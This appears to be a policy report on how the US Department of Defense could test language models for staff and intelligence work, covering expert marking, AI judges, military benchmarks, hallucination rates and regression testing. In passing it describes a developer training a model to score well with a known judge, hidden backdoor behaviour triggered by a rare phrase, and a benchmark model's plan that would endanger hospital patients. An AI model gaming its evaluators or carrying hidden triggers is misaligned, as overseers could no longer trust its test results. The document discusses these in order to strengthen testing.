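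Experts make mistakes and disagree, and a simple percentage can hide how much. Suppose two analysts each check the same 200 claims, and each marks 180 as supported and 20 as unsupported. They agree on 184 claims, or 92%, which sounds excellent. But both mark most claims as supported, so they would agree on 82% even if each distributed those marks at random:

chance agreement = (0.9 × 0.9) + (0.1 × 0.1) = 0.82

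A standard measure called Cohen's kappa allows for this. It is 0 when two people agree no more than chance would predict, and 1 when they agree completely:

kappa = (0.92 − 0.82) ÷ (1 − 0.82) = 0.56

The result is modest because the analysts agreed on only 12 of the 28 claims that at least one of them marked as unsupported. Unsupported claims matter most, so the team should clarify its marking rules before it trusts the scores.

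The experts should mark the summaries separately, without knowing which model or person wrote each one, and a third expert can settle disagreements. Testers can also plant errors in some summaries, such as moving a depot across the river, and count how many the experts catch. If the experts catch only 80% of planted errors, finding no critical errors in 299 summaries doesn't show that the critical error rate is below 1%.

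Accuracy scores also don't show whether a summary helped anyone. DOT&E notes in its annual report that surveys are often the only way to assess users' workload, fatigue and frustration, and calls for scientific survey design. O'Brien would also record how long users take to do a task, and how often they succeed, with and without the model. Where possible, this comparison is stronger than a survey, because people can enjoy using a tool that makes their work worse.

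### Using one model to mark another

A second language model, often called a judge, can mark thousands of summaries in the time an expert takes to read a few. O'Brien considers judges suitable for simple tasks with one correct answer, such as recalling a fact, but prefers experts for summaries. Models have improved a great deal since she wrote that in September 2025, so a general rule against using them to mark summaries may be out of date. It would be better to compare each judge's marks with experts' marks on the task in question.

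The measurement is necessary because a judge's errors become part of the score. Suppose 5% of a model's claims are unsupported. The judge catches 90% of those, and it wrongly flags 4% of the supported claims. The share it flags is:

(0.05 × 0.90) + (0.95 × 0.04) = 8.3%

The model therefore looks much worse than it is. A lenient judge, which catches 60% of unsupported claims and wrongly flags 1% of the others, would flag only about 4% of all claims. If the limit were 4.5%, the model would fail with the strict judge but pass with the lenient one, even though its true error rate is 5%.

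If testers know how often the judge makes each kind of mistake, they can correct the result:

true rate = (share flagged − false flag rate) ÷ (catch rate − false flag rate)

= (0.083 − 0.04) ÷ (0.90 − 0.04) = 5%

To learn those rates, experts have to mark some of the same claims. Random sampling is inefficient, because 300 claims would include only about 15 unsupported ones. If the judge caught 14 of the 15, its true catch rate could be anywhere from about 68% to almost 100%. Planting 200 errors gives a much tighter estimate. If the judge caught 180 of them, the range would be roughly 85% to 94%.

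However, planted errors may be easier to spot than those a model makes on its own. The danger is greatest when the same model, or a closely related one, both writes and marks the summaries, because it may misread a table the same way both times. The corrected score would then look precise without being accurate. Testers should choose a judge from a different developer and still have experts check a sample of the claims it passes.

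Judges can also have biases unrelated to the facts. A judge that compares two summaries may favour whichever comes first, which testers can detect by swapping the order. It may also favour long or confident answers. A company that knew which judge the Army used could train its model to score well with that judge, so testers should withhold the judge's identity from the developer, as they do the independent test dataset.

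For the commander's summary, ordinary software could compare every location, time and unit name with the experts' list, since each has one right answer, and a judge could check the remaining claims. Experts would then review whatever the software and the judge flagged, a random sample of what they passed, and every case where a mistake could be critical. This would reduce the 299 hours of marking without leaving the most dangerous errors to a judge.

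### One use, or the whole model

Jordan and Sparrow divide a model's trustworthiness into three parts: when people use it correctly, it dependably does what its designers intended; it dependably avoids doing undesirable things; and the people who work with it dependably use it correctly. Testers can examine all three for the summary tool, because its purpose is to produce a one-page summary and correct use means giving it the right kind of typed report. Nobody has defined correct use for Gemini as a whole, so testers have no standard for measuring any of the three.

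The Department can still set some requirements for a whole model. It can specify how quickly the model responds, how often the service may be unavailable, whether it keeps records, whether an operator can stop it, and which known attacks it must resist. These are valid criteria, and many apply to every use. But they don't measure whether the model's output is correct, so a model could meet them all and still place a depot on the wrong side of a river.

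The Department could also set a limit on the error rate for the whole platform. Each month, experts could mark a random sample of 1,000 requests and their answers, and no more than 3% of the answers could be seriously wrong. That is a real success criterion, and it would provide much better evidence of quality than the number of users does. However, the Department could measure the error rate only after people had started using the model, and a sample of that size would probably miss rare but dangerous requests.

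The Department could instead require a model to pass separate tests for, say, 30 common uses. Supporters of general-purpose models could argue that a model that does well on 30 varied tasks will probably do well on the next one, and employers make much the same assumption when they hire people. This assumption is reasonable for a closely related task, such as summarising reports on naval forces instead of ground forces. It is much weaker for choosing targets, where the model would have to weigh conflicting reports and a critical error could kill someone.

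A separate requirement for each important use is therefore the most dependable option, and marking the tests would take less work than it sounds. If each of the 378 AI use cases that the Department had reported by February 2026 needed 299 hours of marking, the total would be about 113,000 hours, or a year's work for 57 people. (Many of those uses probably don't involve language models, and some would need far larger tests.) That is few for a Department with 3 million workers, although the people best able to list the 20 critical facts in a report are often those commanders can least spare. O'Brien acknowledges that good tests take a substantial investment to design, but adds that evaluators can reuse them to monitor a system over time.

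## Do benchmark scores show that a model is fit for a military task?

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks with a scoring rule. Once it exists, a tester can run it on a new model in an afternoon, whereas experts can take weeks to mark hundreds of summaries. Researchers published at least three military benchmarks for language models in 2026. The best models scored above 90% on the main measure of each, but those scores are weaker evidence of fitness for staff work than they look.

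### Three military benchmarks

*ARMOR 2025* (Johns, Jin and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models know the legal and ethical rules that bind American forces. *WARBENCH* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) has models write battle plans, then scores the tactics and checks whether the plans are legal. Park, In and colleagues (2026) test knowledge of US doctrine and defence news in *SALUTE*, and also train their own military model.

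| | ARMOR 2025 | WARBENCH | SALUTE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Items | 519 multiple-choice questions | 136 scenarios | 973 multiple-choice and 2,638 open questions |
| Who wrote them | Claude, GPT and Gemini models, with people checking every item | Researchers, using records of conflicts since 1945, with expert review | AI models, with GPT-5 as filter and practitioners auditing 400 items |
| Scoring | Answer key | Three AI models apply checklists by experts in military law | Answer key, or an AI model for open answers |
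| Models in the results | 20 | 9 | 11 |
| Best | Gemini 2.0 and GPT-4o, 95.4% | Claude Opus 4.6, 92.0% legal compliance | GPT-5, 92.2% on multiple choice |
| Worst | Mistral 7B, 81.1% | Llama-3.2-3B, 31.0% legal compliance | Tulu-3-8B, 63.0% on multiple choice |

(The text of the ARMOR 2025 paper gives the number of models as 21, but its results table lists 20.)

Johns and colleagues took their questions from the Pentagon's law of war manual, a Marine Corps text on rules of engagement and the military's ethics regulation. Models did worst on moral reasoning and the treatment of detainees. They seldom refused to answer (the highest refusal rate was 1.7%). The team still concluded that using general-purpose models for military decision support without extra controls would be premature.

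WARBENCH is a harder benchmark that assesses whether each plan is legal and scores its tactics from 0 to 1. In one scenario, rebels hold a six-storey building next to a crowded maternity hospital. The model commands four tanks with 18 shells between them and must reopen a supply road. Claude Opus 4.6's tactics scores averaged 0.84 with full information, 0.74 when the testers removed 40% of the details, and 0.48 when they replaced 40% with contradictory reports. Li and colleagues concluded that current models are not ready to make tactical decisions unsupervised.

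Park and colleagues, from two Korean universities and the defence company Hanwha Systems, conclude mainly that extra training on military material helps small models. They do not intend their model for real operations.

### Choosing a rule and following it

One ARMOR 2025 question describes an attack that will probably kill 15 civilians and asks which of three options meets the requirements of doctrine on civilian harm. An officer planning an attack gets much less help. Without being told that the decision involves civilian harm, the officer has to notice that the building behind the target is a hospital and then work out what the law requires.

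This difference seems to matter a lot, because a multiple-choice question that names the legal issue cannot test whether a model would notice that the law applies. Li and colleagues concluded that failing to notice this was the main reason models broke the law.

Six model families appear in both sets of results. DeepSeek and Llama are the easiest to compare, because both benchmarks used fairly similar versions of them. On ARMOR 2025, DeepSeek V3 scored 94.8% and Llama 4 scored 94.3%. On WARBENCH's measure of legal compliance, DeepSeek-V3.2 scored 82.2% and a version of Llama 4 scored 75.6%. The gap between the two models was half a point on ARMOR 2025, where they had to choose rules, but almost seven points on WARBENCH, where they had to follow them. This comparison is rough, because the versions may not be identical and the legal questions differ.

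DeepSeek's plan for the hospital scenario shows that a model can discuss a rule and still break it. The plan discusses proportionality and forbids the tanks to fire explosive shells at the rebels' building, in case it collapses onto the hospital. But it also orders snipers to shoot the fuel cans on rebel vehicles. According to Li and colleagues, some of those vehicles are parked in the courtyard that the building shares with the hospital, so the fires could kill the patients the plan was supposed to protect.

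WARBENCH is closer to staff work, but the model still writes only one plan in reply to one prompt. Staff officers ask for missing information, argue with colleagues and rewrite the plan when the commander changes the objective. Johns and colleagues acknowledge that their benchmark leaves out long-term planning, coordination and enemy deception. They interpret a high score as competence at structured judgements, "not as readiness for autonomous use".

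Benchmarks can also understate how well a model would perform in the tool a unit would use. The ARMOR 2025 team gave the models no examples and no instruction to reason step by step. A headquarters could give the model the law of war manual and tell it to list the legal limits before it proposes anything. When Li and colleagues switched on the reasoning modes of five models, legal compliance rose by 3.8 percentage points on average. A fair test of a tool would use the same documents, instructions and settings as the unit.

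### Admitting ignorance

Every ARMOR 2025 question has a right answer among its options, so the benchmark cannot show whether a model answers "I don't know" when it lacks the information. *HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, April 2025) tested this by asking 13 models, mostly from 2024, about animals, medicines, businesses and events that do not exist. Llama 3.1 405B answered as if they were real 6.9% of the time, GPT-4o 42.3% and Mistral 7B 86.4%. None of the questions was military, but an intelligence officer who mistypes the name of a missile would be asking a similar question.

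The rate depends heavily on the task. Bang and colleagues also cite a public leaderboard on which GPT-4o put unsupported material in only 1.5% of its summaries of news articles. A model that is unreliable when it answers from memory can therefore be quite reliable when it works from a document.

Newer models vary just as much. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026) tests factual recall in fields such as law, health and software. It defines the hallucination rate as the number of wrong answers divided by all the questions that a model failed to get right, including those it declined. In October 2026, Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest rate, 4%. Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy, 68%, and a net score (right answers minus wrong ones) of 46. Its hallucination rate follows from those two figures:

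wrong answers = 68 − 46 = 22 in every 100 questions

hallucination rate = 22 ÷ (100 − 68) = about 69%

Gemini 4 Carbon had a net score of 54 and a hallucination rate of 11%, which means that it got about 59 questions in 100 right and only 5 wrong. Fable knew more, but it also gave over four times as many wrong answers. An officer who can check every answer might prefer Fable, while one who has to act on the answer at once would probably be safer with Carbon. (These rates are not comparable with those in HalluLens, which used different questions and a different formula.)

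Progress has been uneven. *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (2026) reports that between 3.6% and 5.0% of the software packages mentioned by five recent models did not exist. The best of the five did no better than the best model of 2024. Invented packages are a security problem because an attacker can publish malicious software under a name that models tend to invent.

Buyers should also be careful with rates that a developer publishes, because they can change. On the day OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra, it changed the model's reported hallucination rate from 4.2% to 2% between 3:00 and 5:30 p.m., according to Fortune's *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics amid rare delay* (2026). A buyer with a 3% limit would have rejected the model before the change and accepted it afterward. OpenAI said it had made fixes so that its figures would give the best estimate of the available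 model's performance.

The military could fairly cheaply build its own test of whether a model treats false names as real. For *PhantomBench*, Jung and Gonen (2026) made more than 60,000 false names by recombining parts of real ones, and their method works with any list of terms. The Army could apply it to the names of weapons and units, then check that none of the new names belongs to a real one. The wording of the questions would matter. Six small models treated a false name as real 16% of the time when Jung and Gonen asked whether the thing existed, but 33% of the time when they asked what it meant, which is the kind of question officers usually ask.

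### Clues, contestants and leaks

A model can sometimes find the right option without knowing the subject. Johns and colleagues print three sample questions, and the correct option is the longest in all three. This could be a coincidence (the odds are 1 in 27), and three questions are too few to judge the other 516. The team could easily check by scoring a program that always picks the longest option, and by showing the models the options without the question. If either method scored much higher than the 33% expected from guessing, part of the 95.4% would be due to clues. Park and colleagues had GPT-5 look for clues of this kind, including differences in length, when it filtered their multiple-choice questions.

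All three benchmarks also use some of the models they test to write questions, filter them or judge answers. Johns and colleagues limited the resulting bias by having three model families write equal shares of the questions, and found that GPT's questions were the hardest for the other models. In SALUTE, GPT-5 filtered the questions and then got the highest score, perhaps partly because it had kept questions whose answers it agreed with. All 400 items passed the practitioners' audit, but this is only partly reassuring because an item could fail one criterion, such as factual correctness, and still pass.

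In WARBENCH, Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.2 graded every model's plans, including their own. On 27 trial scenarios, five candidate judges agreed with human experts 89% of the time when they used the experts' checklists and 71% of the time without them. Even with the checklists, the judges disagreed with the experts 11% of the time, which is large compared with the 3.5-point gap between Claude and GPT in legal compliance. Li and colleagues could recalculate the ranking without the grades each model gave its own plans.

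The ranking also depends on how they treat refusals. GPT-5.4 Pro had a compliance score of 88.5% and DeepSeek-V3.2 had 82.2%, but these scores appear to cover only the scenarios that each model answered. GPT refused 18.4% of scenarios and DeepSeek 4.4%. If a refusal counts as a failure, the order reverses:

GPT-5.4 Pro = 88.5% × (100% − 18.4%) = about 72%

DeepSeek-V3.2 = 82.2% × (100% − 4.4%) = about 79%

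Counting refusals as failures makes sense for a unit that depends on the tool in an emergency. It makes less sense for a staff that has time to write its own plan, since a refusal does less harm than an illegal plan.

Test items can also leak into a model's training data. To screen for this, Li and colleagues gave models the opening of a scenario and discarded the scenario if the models continued it with the historical record. They also ran a statistical test for memorised text, but only on open models, because it requires access to a model's internal probabilities. The three closed models, which had the highest compliance scores, were therefore checked less thoroughly. Even with names removed, a model might recognise the 2008 battle for Chad's capital from a rebel advance across the desert, a besieged presidential palace and foreign troops at the airport.

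For ARMOR 2025, it does not matter that the law of war manual is public, since a model is supposed to know the law, but publishing the test's questions and answers can make scores less reliable. Some teams therefore keep their tests secret. The full set of questions in JointStaffBench, which tests knowledge of joint military publications, is closed to people outside the military. Secrecy protects the scores, but it also prevents outsiders from finding questions that give away their answers and errors in the answer key. Bang and colleagues avoid this trade-off by having software write new questions from Wikipedia for every test. On their short factual questions, scores varied little between repeated tests, with an average standard deviation of about one percentage point. The Department could generate questions from its manuals in the same way.

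### No human score and no pass mark

ARMOR 2025 and WARBENCH do not report how well people do on the same items, and neither do SALUTE's main results, so a score of 95.4% is hard to interpret. If military lawyers scored 99.5%, the best models would make about nine times as many mistakes as the lawyers. If the lawyers scored 88%, some of the questions would probably be ambiguous or wrong, and a higher score might mean only that the models shared the question writers' habits.

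Human scores have changed how people read other benchmarks. Experts with doctorates score about 65% on GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard science questions, according to Artificial Analysis. A model that scores 70% is therefore doing well, though the number alone looks poor.

None of the three teams justifies a pass mark. Li and colleagues want procurement rules to demand high compliance scores but do not say how high. On ARMOR 2025, 15 of the 20 models would pass at 90%, and three would pass at 95%. GPT-3.5 Turbo, an early ChatGPT model that few people would now trust with legal advice, scored 89.6%. The top ten models are within about two points, or 11 questions, of each other, so a small change in the questions could easily change which of them pass.

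A pass mark should come from the harm that mistakes would do. Suppose a headquarters makes ten decisions a day that each involve one legal constraint, and that WARBENCH's figures carried over exactly to its work. A model with 92% compliance would propose about eight illegal actions every ten days, on average:

10 × (100% − 92%) = 0.8 a day

Lawyers might catch most of these, but nobody would choose 92% as a limit after doing this calculation. The Department would need a similar argument for any pass mark on its planned objectivity benchmarks.

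### Does military training beat a better general model?

If general models lack military knowledge, more training on military material is the obvious remedy. SALUTE offers the most detailed evidence. Park and colleagues began with Qwen3-8B-Base, a small open model. They trained it on US military documents, then on 255,000 questions and answers about doctrine and defence news, and finally on pairs of better and worse answers. (They mixed in general material so that it would not forget other skills.)

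| Model | Multiple choice | Open questions (out of 100) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B-Base, before military training | 72.0% | 56.0 |
| Salute-LLM, after military training | 86.0% | 64.5 |
| Qwen3-30B, a larger general model | 78.1% | 62.8 |
| GPT-5 | 92.2% | 72.3 |

Training halved the small model's errors on multiple-choice questions, and it outscored a general model almost four times its size. GPT-5 still answered 60 more of the 973 questions correctly. Salute-LLM also had an advantage because the same process produced its practice questions and the original test questions, though from different passages. GPT-5's lead might be larger on a test written by another team.

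The American company EdgeRunner AI trained an open OpenAI model on 1.6 million military records and compared it with GPT-5 (FitzGerald, Lazaridis and colleagues, 2025, *EdgeRunner 20B*). It used four tests of its own, on combat arms, combat medicine, cyber operations and general military knowledge, and ran each at three levels of reasoning effort. Of the 12 comparisons, EdgeRunner's model won three, GPT-5 won two and seven were ties.

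A tie here means that the test found no statistically significant difference, which doesn't show that the models are equal. At medium effort, EdgeRunner's model made 39% more errors than GPT-5 on the cyber test, which has only 142 questions, and the result still counted as a tie. At high effort on the medical test, it made about 69% more errors, which counted as a loss. The company keeps the questions and absolute scores secret for security reasons, so readers cannot tell whether 39% more errors means an error rate of about 7% instead of 5%, or 56% instead of 40%. Military staff can ask to audit the data.

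Military training could also make a model more likely to invent answers. Bang and colleagues cite research in which using such training to teach a model new facts had this effect, and Jung and Gonen found that specialised medical and legal models often did worse with false names than smaller general models. Both military teams ran TruthfulQA, a test built on popular misconceptions, but the results are not conclusive because, according to Bang and colleagues, the test measures factual accuracy instead of invention, contains some wrong answers and has leaked into training data. A test with false names of weapons would be more useful.

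On this evidence, military training makes small models much better at military questions, but there is no good reason to think it makes them better than the best general models. The comparison with GPT-5 is also out of date, because OpenAI has since released several stronger models.

A small military model could still be the right choice for a unit without a reliable network. The alternatives are other models that run on a laptop, and some of those perform very poorly. The three small models in WARBENCH scored between 31% and 38.5% on legal compliance. Compressing them to run faster lowered their scores to between 7.5% and 14.5%. EdgeRunner's model is several times larger and was not in that test, so the Army would have to measure its legal compliance separately, in the compressed form that soldiers would carry.

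### Ruling models out

The researchers reasonably defend their benchmarks by arguing that a test can be useful without proving fitness. Johns and colleagues propose ARMOR 2025 as a screening test for purchasing, to check that a model knows the basic rules before it enters a secure network. A model that cannot pick the rule on proportionality from three options is unlikely to apply it correctly under pressure. Passing is much weaker evidence of fitness, since a model may pick the right rule and still order snipers to set fire to vehicles beside a hospital.

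Ruling out a model by its benchmark score works best when the model fails by a wide margin. Llama-3.2-3B scored 31% on WARBENCH, and no plausible error by the judges would raise that to an acceptable score, so the result is a sound reason to keep the model away from targeting. A narrow failure needs closer checking because the scoring method may account for it. ARMOR 2025, for example, counts any reply that does not match option A, B or C as a refusal, so a model could lose marks for the format of its answers as well as for gaps in its knowledge of the law.

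Benchmarks also let testers compare candidate models with little effort. Testers could use them to reduce 20 models to four, then have their experts evaluate only those four. They should choose benchmarks that resemble the intended use. For an intelligence tool, how often a model invents answers is probably more informative than its score on questions about military doctrine.

### How to link a score to a mission

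To find out whether benchmark scores predict performance, the Department would have to measure both. It could choose 12 models with a wide range of ARMOR 2025 scores and have staff teams use them to draft orders in a planning exercise. Each team would work with several models in random order, and some sessions would use no model. Military lawyers who didn't know which model had helped would count the drafts with a serious legal error. Commanders would judge separately whether the orders would have achieved the mission.

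When researchers test whether benchmark scores predict performance on a military task, their sample size is the number of models, however many questions the benchmark contains. With 12 models, a correlation weaker than about 0.58 would not be statistically significant at the usual 5% level. The researchers would also have to look at the best models separately, because a benchmark could distinguish Mistral 7B from GPT-4o perfectly and still be useless for choosing between two models that both score 95%.

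Suppose serious errors fell steadily from 20% of drafts at a score of 80% to 2% at a score of 96%. The Department could then estimate how many errors its lawyers can catch and read the pass mark off the curve. If instead models with scores above 94% had error rates anywhere from 1% to 15%, no pass mark in that range would be justified. Either way, the researchers should use the curve to predict the error rates of a few new models before testing them in the same exercise, since a curve that fits 12 models may not fit the next one.

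The Department could first run a smaller study that gives models the information staffs had at each stage of a past exercise. Lawyers would mark the models' orders alongside the ones the staffs wrote. This would not measure how a model affects the people who use it, but it would provide the missing human score.

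## Can testing keep up with model updates, and who would do it?

If the Department of Defense measured how 12 models affected staff work, AI companies would probably replace several of them before anyone had analysed the results. The Department's 30-day target for deploying new models makes the problem worse. A test result describes one version of a model, so after each update it is unclear how much of the old evidence still applies.

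### What carries over to a new version

Suppose an intelligence unit has tested a model that summarises reports, and the company then releases a new version. Most of the unit's preparation is still useful, because the requirement, thresholds, test reports, lists of critical facts and marking rules all describe the job, which hasn't changed. But the scores may no longer hold, because the company could have retrained the whole model. The new version might be better on average but worse at reading scanned tables.

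Engineers handle model updates through regression testing, in which they rerun old tests on a new version to see whether anything that used to work has stopped working. The Department of Defense's manual on operational testing of AI requires test plans to state how often developers retrain a model, which regression tests it then needs, and how changes in its performance relate to earlier tests. This information would be just as useful for a language model.

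The unit learns most by comparing the versions report by report. Suppose both versions summarise the same 300 reports, and both do well on 288 and make a critical error on one. The old version alone makes a critical error on two, and the new version alone does so on nine. Only those 11 reports distinguish the versions. If the two were equally good, the new one would do worse on nine or more of the 11 only about 3% of the time, so the unit should suspect that the new version is worse.

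The score can also stay the same when the errors change, for example if the old and new versions each fail on five reports but not the same five. Analysts who learned to double-check scanned tables because the old version misread them may now be checking the wrong thing.

Regression tests can't find failures that nobody has written a test for. If the new version can search other databases, for example, the old 300 reports don't test how well it does so. The tests can also become less reliable with reuse. If a company hosts the model, it might be able to see the reports the unit sends, and a later version might learn from them. The unit should therefore replace some of the reports each time and keep enough of the old ones to compare versions.

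A tool can also change even if its model stays the same. The company might alter its safety filters or the hidden instructions sent with each request, and the unit might add documents for the model to search. Someone has to decide in advance which of these changes require a full retest.

### The cost of testing everything again

Suppose a headquarters uses one language model for 40 tasks and wants to show that serious errors occur in fewer than 1% of cases in each. As with the launcher detector, each task needs 299 trials without a serious error. The company that makes the model releases six versions a year.

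40 uses × 299 trials = 11,960 trials per version

11,960 trials × 6 versions = 71,760 trials a year

If each trial takes an hour of experts' time, the testing is a full year's work for about 36 people. To finish within 30 days of each release, the headquarters would need about 70 people, who would have no testing to do in the following month. If it let users choose among models from eight companies, each releasing six versions a year, it would need to run 574,080 trials a year.

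Even a model that meets the limit can fail the test by chance. If its true error rate were 0.1% in every use, ten times better than the limit, it would still make at least one error in 299 trials about 26% of the time. Each new version would therefore fail the test in about ten of the 40 uses. Allowing one error in 473 trials supports the same claim and would reduce false alarms to about three per version, but it would raise the load to 18,920 trials per version.

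The headquarters can cut the work in three ways:

- **Risk tiers.** Twenty-five of the uses are office tasks in which the author checks the result, so a limit of 10% is enough, and each needs only 29 trials. Ten uses, such as drafting maintenance reports, keep the 1% limit. So do five that support decisions about targets.
- **Shared test sets.** The 25 office tasks fall into five categories, and one test covers each category. Four of the ten middle uses are the same job at different bases, so they can share a test.
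- **Automated marking.** Software and a second language model mark the lower two tiers first. Experts then read one answer in five, including everything that the software flagged.

| After each step | Trials per version | Trials that people mark per version | Trials that people mark per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every use tested separately | 11,960 | 11,960 | 71,760 |
| Risk tiers | 5,210 | 5,210 | 31,260 |
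| Shared test sets | 3,733 | 3,733 | 22,398 |
| Automated marking | 3,733 | 1,943 | 11,658 |

The experts' work falls by more than 80%, to the equivalent of about six people working full-time. Automating regression tests as far as possible is also official policy for the systems that the manual covers.

Most of the remaining marking, 1,495 of 1,943 trials, is for the five targeting uses. People should mark all of these because one missed error could kill someone. People also have to list the critical facts in new test reports. They are needed in trials of how analysts use the tool as well, because software can't show whether an analyst at the end of a night shift will notice a mistake.

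A 1% limit may be too loose for targeting. A 0.1% limit would require 2,995 trials for each of the five uses, or 14,975 in total, which is more than the original plan needed for all 40 uses. Testing six versions a year would take 89,850 trials. The obvious remedy is to update the targeting tools only once a year. The office tasks can get every new version within weeks, since testing them takes only 145 trials.

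### The 30-day target

The Department has trouble installing models within 30 days, even before anyone tests the quality of their answers. In *The AI Acquisition Nexus*, Navy lieutenant Courtney (2026) compares how the Army, Navy and Air Force buy AI and reports that network authorisation routinely takes three to six months or longer in all three. The Army may need separate authorisations for its office network and for computers in the field. Kane and Chaudhry give longer times and cite a mid-2026 survey of Department decision-makers.

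| Target or reported time | Length |
|---|---|
| Target for deploying a new model | 30 days after public release |
| Authorisation in the three services (Courtney) | 3 to 6 months or longer |
| A single authorisation (Kane and Chaudhry) | Up to 12 to 18 months |
| Survey of decision-makers, mid-2026 | Nobody reported less than 6 months |

These figures probably describe different systems, and updating a service that already has permission may take less time. But if a company releases a version every two months, a model that gets permission after six months is three versions behind, and one that gets it after 18 months is nine versions behind.

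Authorisation concerns security, so testers could measure the model's performance on a separate network while it awaits approval. At present, they would often have months to do this. If the Department cut authorisation to 30 days, performance testing could easily become the slowest step, and officials would be tempted to skip it.

Kane and Chaudhry want frequently updated models to receive provisional security approval by default and then be monitored continuously. They would also keep a separate, independent check of whether the model does what its vendor claims, which is sensible.

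The Department could meet its target and still test dangerous uses properly by running two versions at once. GenAI.mil would offer the new version for email within 30 days, while a targeting cell would keep the version it had tested until the new one passed. This would work only if the Department's contract required the company to keep the old version running.

### Fewer testers and less coordination

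The offices that would organise this work have lost people. In May 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth cut the staff of the Pentagon's operational test office roughly in half and gave it seven days to comply, according to Kane and Chaudhry. They write that the office has since removed nearly 100 programmes from its oversight list and has not adapted its methods to general-purpose models that change every few months.

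Programmes removed from the list still undergo testing, because the military services run most of the tests themselves. But the director no longer has to approve these programmes' test plans or report on them separately to Congress. The services lose an outside check while many of them are testing language models for the first time.

CDAO's Responsible AI Division also has few staff. Officials told GAO that the division's job was to speed up AI adoption by building trust through rigorous assessment, testing and monitoring. A 2023 memo authorised ten posts, including one for an AI ethicist. Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026), which summarises GAO's October findings, adds that CDAO is unlikely to fill the division's seven vacancies while it restructures. As of April 2026, 29 of the 64 lines of work in the Department's 2022 responsible AI plan were incomplete.

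According to Kane and Chaudhry, the division had begun to build clearer test processes in spring 2026, then lost staff to a buyout scheme and an order to return to the office. They also wrote in August that the Department had not set up the team Congress wanted for assessing AI models, although the June deadline had passed.

Coordination has suffered too. The Responsible AI Working Council, which brings together officials from across the Department, did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. CDAO officials blamed other priorities, including the generative AI toolkit. Four parts of the Department told GAO that, during the gap, they ran into problems that working together would have helped solve. The Air Force, for instance, had trouble getting examples of good practice from others while it set up its own oversight. The council still has no charter, and GAO warned that it could lapse again.

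The Department agreed by email with GAO's recommendations to give the council a charter and address the division's staffing. Both recommendations were still open in late October, with no completion date, according to EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases*. The charter should be easy to write, but staffing will be harder because Department officials expect the posts to stay empty.

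CDAO's leaders see the reorganisation differently. Andrew Mapes, a senior official there, told Federal News Network that moving under the Pentagon's technology chief had let the office work much more quickly and concentrate on delivering AI. He may well be right about delivery, but delivering models faster also increases the amount of testing needed, and nothing in his account suggests that the office gained testers.

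GAO also surveyed ten parts of the Department in summer 2025, asking each about one AI use case. Seven said they would continuously monitor the system's output after deployment, and three did not know whether they would. Four had not identified any operational risks. Ten hand-picked cases can't show how common these gaps are, but the three uncertain answers about monitoring are worrying.

The Department doesn't have a complete picture of its AI workforce. After an earlier GAO review, it planned to label its AI jobs by September 2026, but said it needed more money to carry out GAO's recommendation in full. GAO's AI workforce recommendations were still open in May 2026.

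These figures exclude the services' own test agencies, which would run most of the trials and do not readily share results. According to Courtney, each service decides for itself how many trials are enough and which statistical methods are valid. In his example, the Air Force has certified software for monitoring aircraft engines. If the Navy wanted to adapt it for ships' turbines, it would evaluate the software from scratch and would not have to read the Air Force's evidence.

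Some of that caution is reasonable, because a ship's turbine works in different conditions from an aircraft engine. It makes much less sense for a common office task. If three services each ran the reduced set of 3,733 trials, the total would be 11,199, almost as many as in the original plan. A joint rule on what evidence is sufficient would avoid most of that duplication without hiring anyone.

### What vendors let testers see

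Testers also need access to the model. Under the Department of Defense's manual, testers of task-specific systems seek contractual access to the training data, the model's internals and the developer's computing environment. A company that sells a general-purpose model may offer only its own test results and an interface for sending questions and receiving answers.

GAO's survey suggests that limited access is a practical problem. According to Bot Mutiny, an Air Force response said that companies' proprietary models lacked transparency about their data, algorithms or characteristics. A Marine Corps response said that tools for responsible AI were not available on classified networks. Even testers with good access to a model might therefore lack the software to examine it.

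Little is publicly known about the terms of the Department's contracts with AI companies. The federal rules on unbiased AI set a minimum for what vendors of language models must provide, which includes neither the training data nor a way to check the company's scores. Kane and Chaudhry write that the Department relies on benchmarks that vendors provide, and that it often can't train AI on data from its own operations because its contracts didn't secure the rights to that data.

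Buyers may also repeat each other's mistakes. GAO reviewed 13 AI purchases at four federal agencies, including the Department. Officials at all four said they were not prepared to collect lessons from their purchases systematically, because no policy required it. GAO warned that agencies were missing chances to share good contract terms on data rights and testing. If one programme office persuades a company to open its records, other offices may never learn how it did so. The Department has agreed to change its policy.

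An interface is enough for a good deal of testing. The intelligence unit can send its 300 reports, mark the summaries and measure critical errors without knowing anything about the model's design. This is often better evidence for the unit's purpose than the training data would be. But an interface leaves some important questions open:

- Did the model learn from the test reports, or from something very similar?
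- Did someone plant hidden behaviour in its training data, which appears only after a rare phrase?
- Is the model that answered today the same one that the unit tested last month?

The last question is the easiest to settle. A contract could require the company to give every version a fixed name, announce changes 30 days ahead and keep the old version available for six months. It could also forbid training on test questions. These terms would probably be much easier to negotiate than access to training data, which companies guard closely, and they would solve most of the problems that updates cause.

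Hidden behaviour is harder to rule out, because even a large number of ordinary questions may never include the phrase that triggers it. For targeting and other dangerous uses, the Department has good reason to insist on deeper access for a few cleared specialists, or to choose a model whose parameters it can inspect. Even that may not be enough, since experts often can't tell from a model's parameters how it will behave.

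### Independent centres and audited vendors

Kane and Chaudhry want Congress to pay for independent test centres in universities and federally funded research centres. They suggest MIT Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, which already evaluate classified systems. The centres would compare models with human analysts on classified data, look for invented answers and attacks, and repeat the tests for each new version. Congress has already told the Department to set up a university institute for defence AI, but that institute's job is mainly training and basic research.

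A centre could keep secret test sets, employ full-time testers, and test each new version once on behalf of all the services. It would have less reason than a vendor to want the model to pass. It would still depend on the Department for money and classified data, so Congress would have to protect its right to report bad results. New staff would also need security clearances, which Kane and Chaudhry say take most of a year. The centre would be best at testing how models handle shared tasks and attacks on the model itself. It couldn't know how one air base writes its maintenance notes, so units would still have to supply examples and define serious errors.

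The Department could instead let vendors run the tests and have auditors check a sample. This is the fastest option because vendors know their models, have plenty of computing power, and can start before a version is public. How well it works depends on what might be wrong with the vendor's results. Suppose a vendor reports 299 trials without a critical error, and government experts re-mark a random 30 of them.

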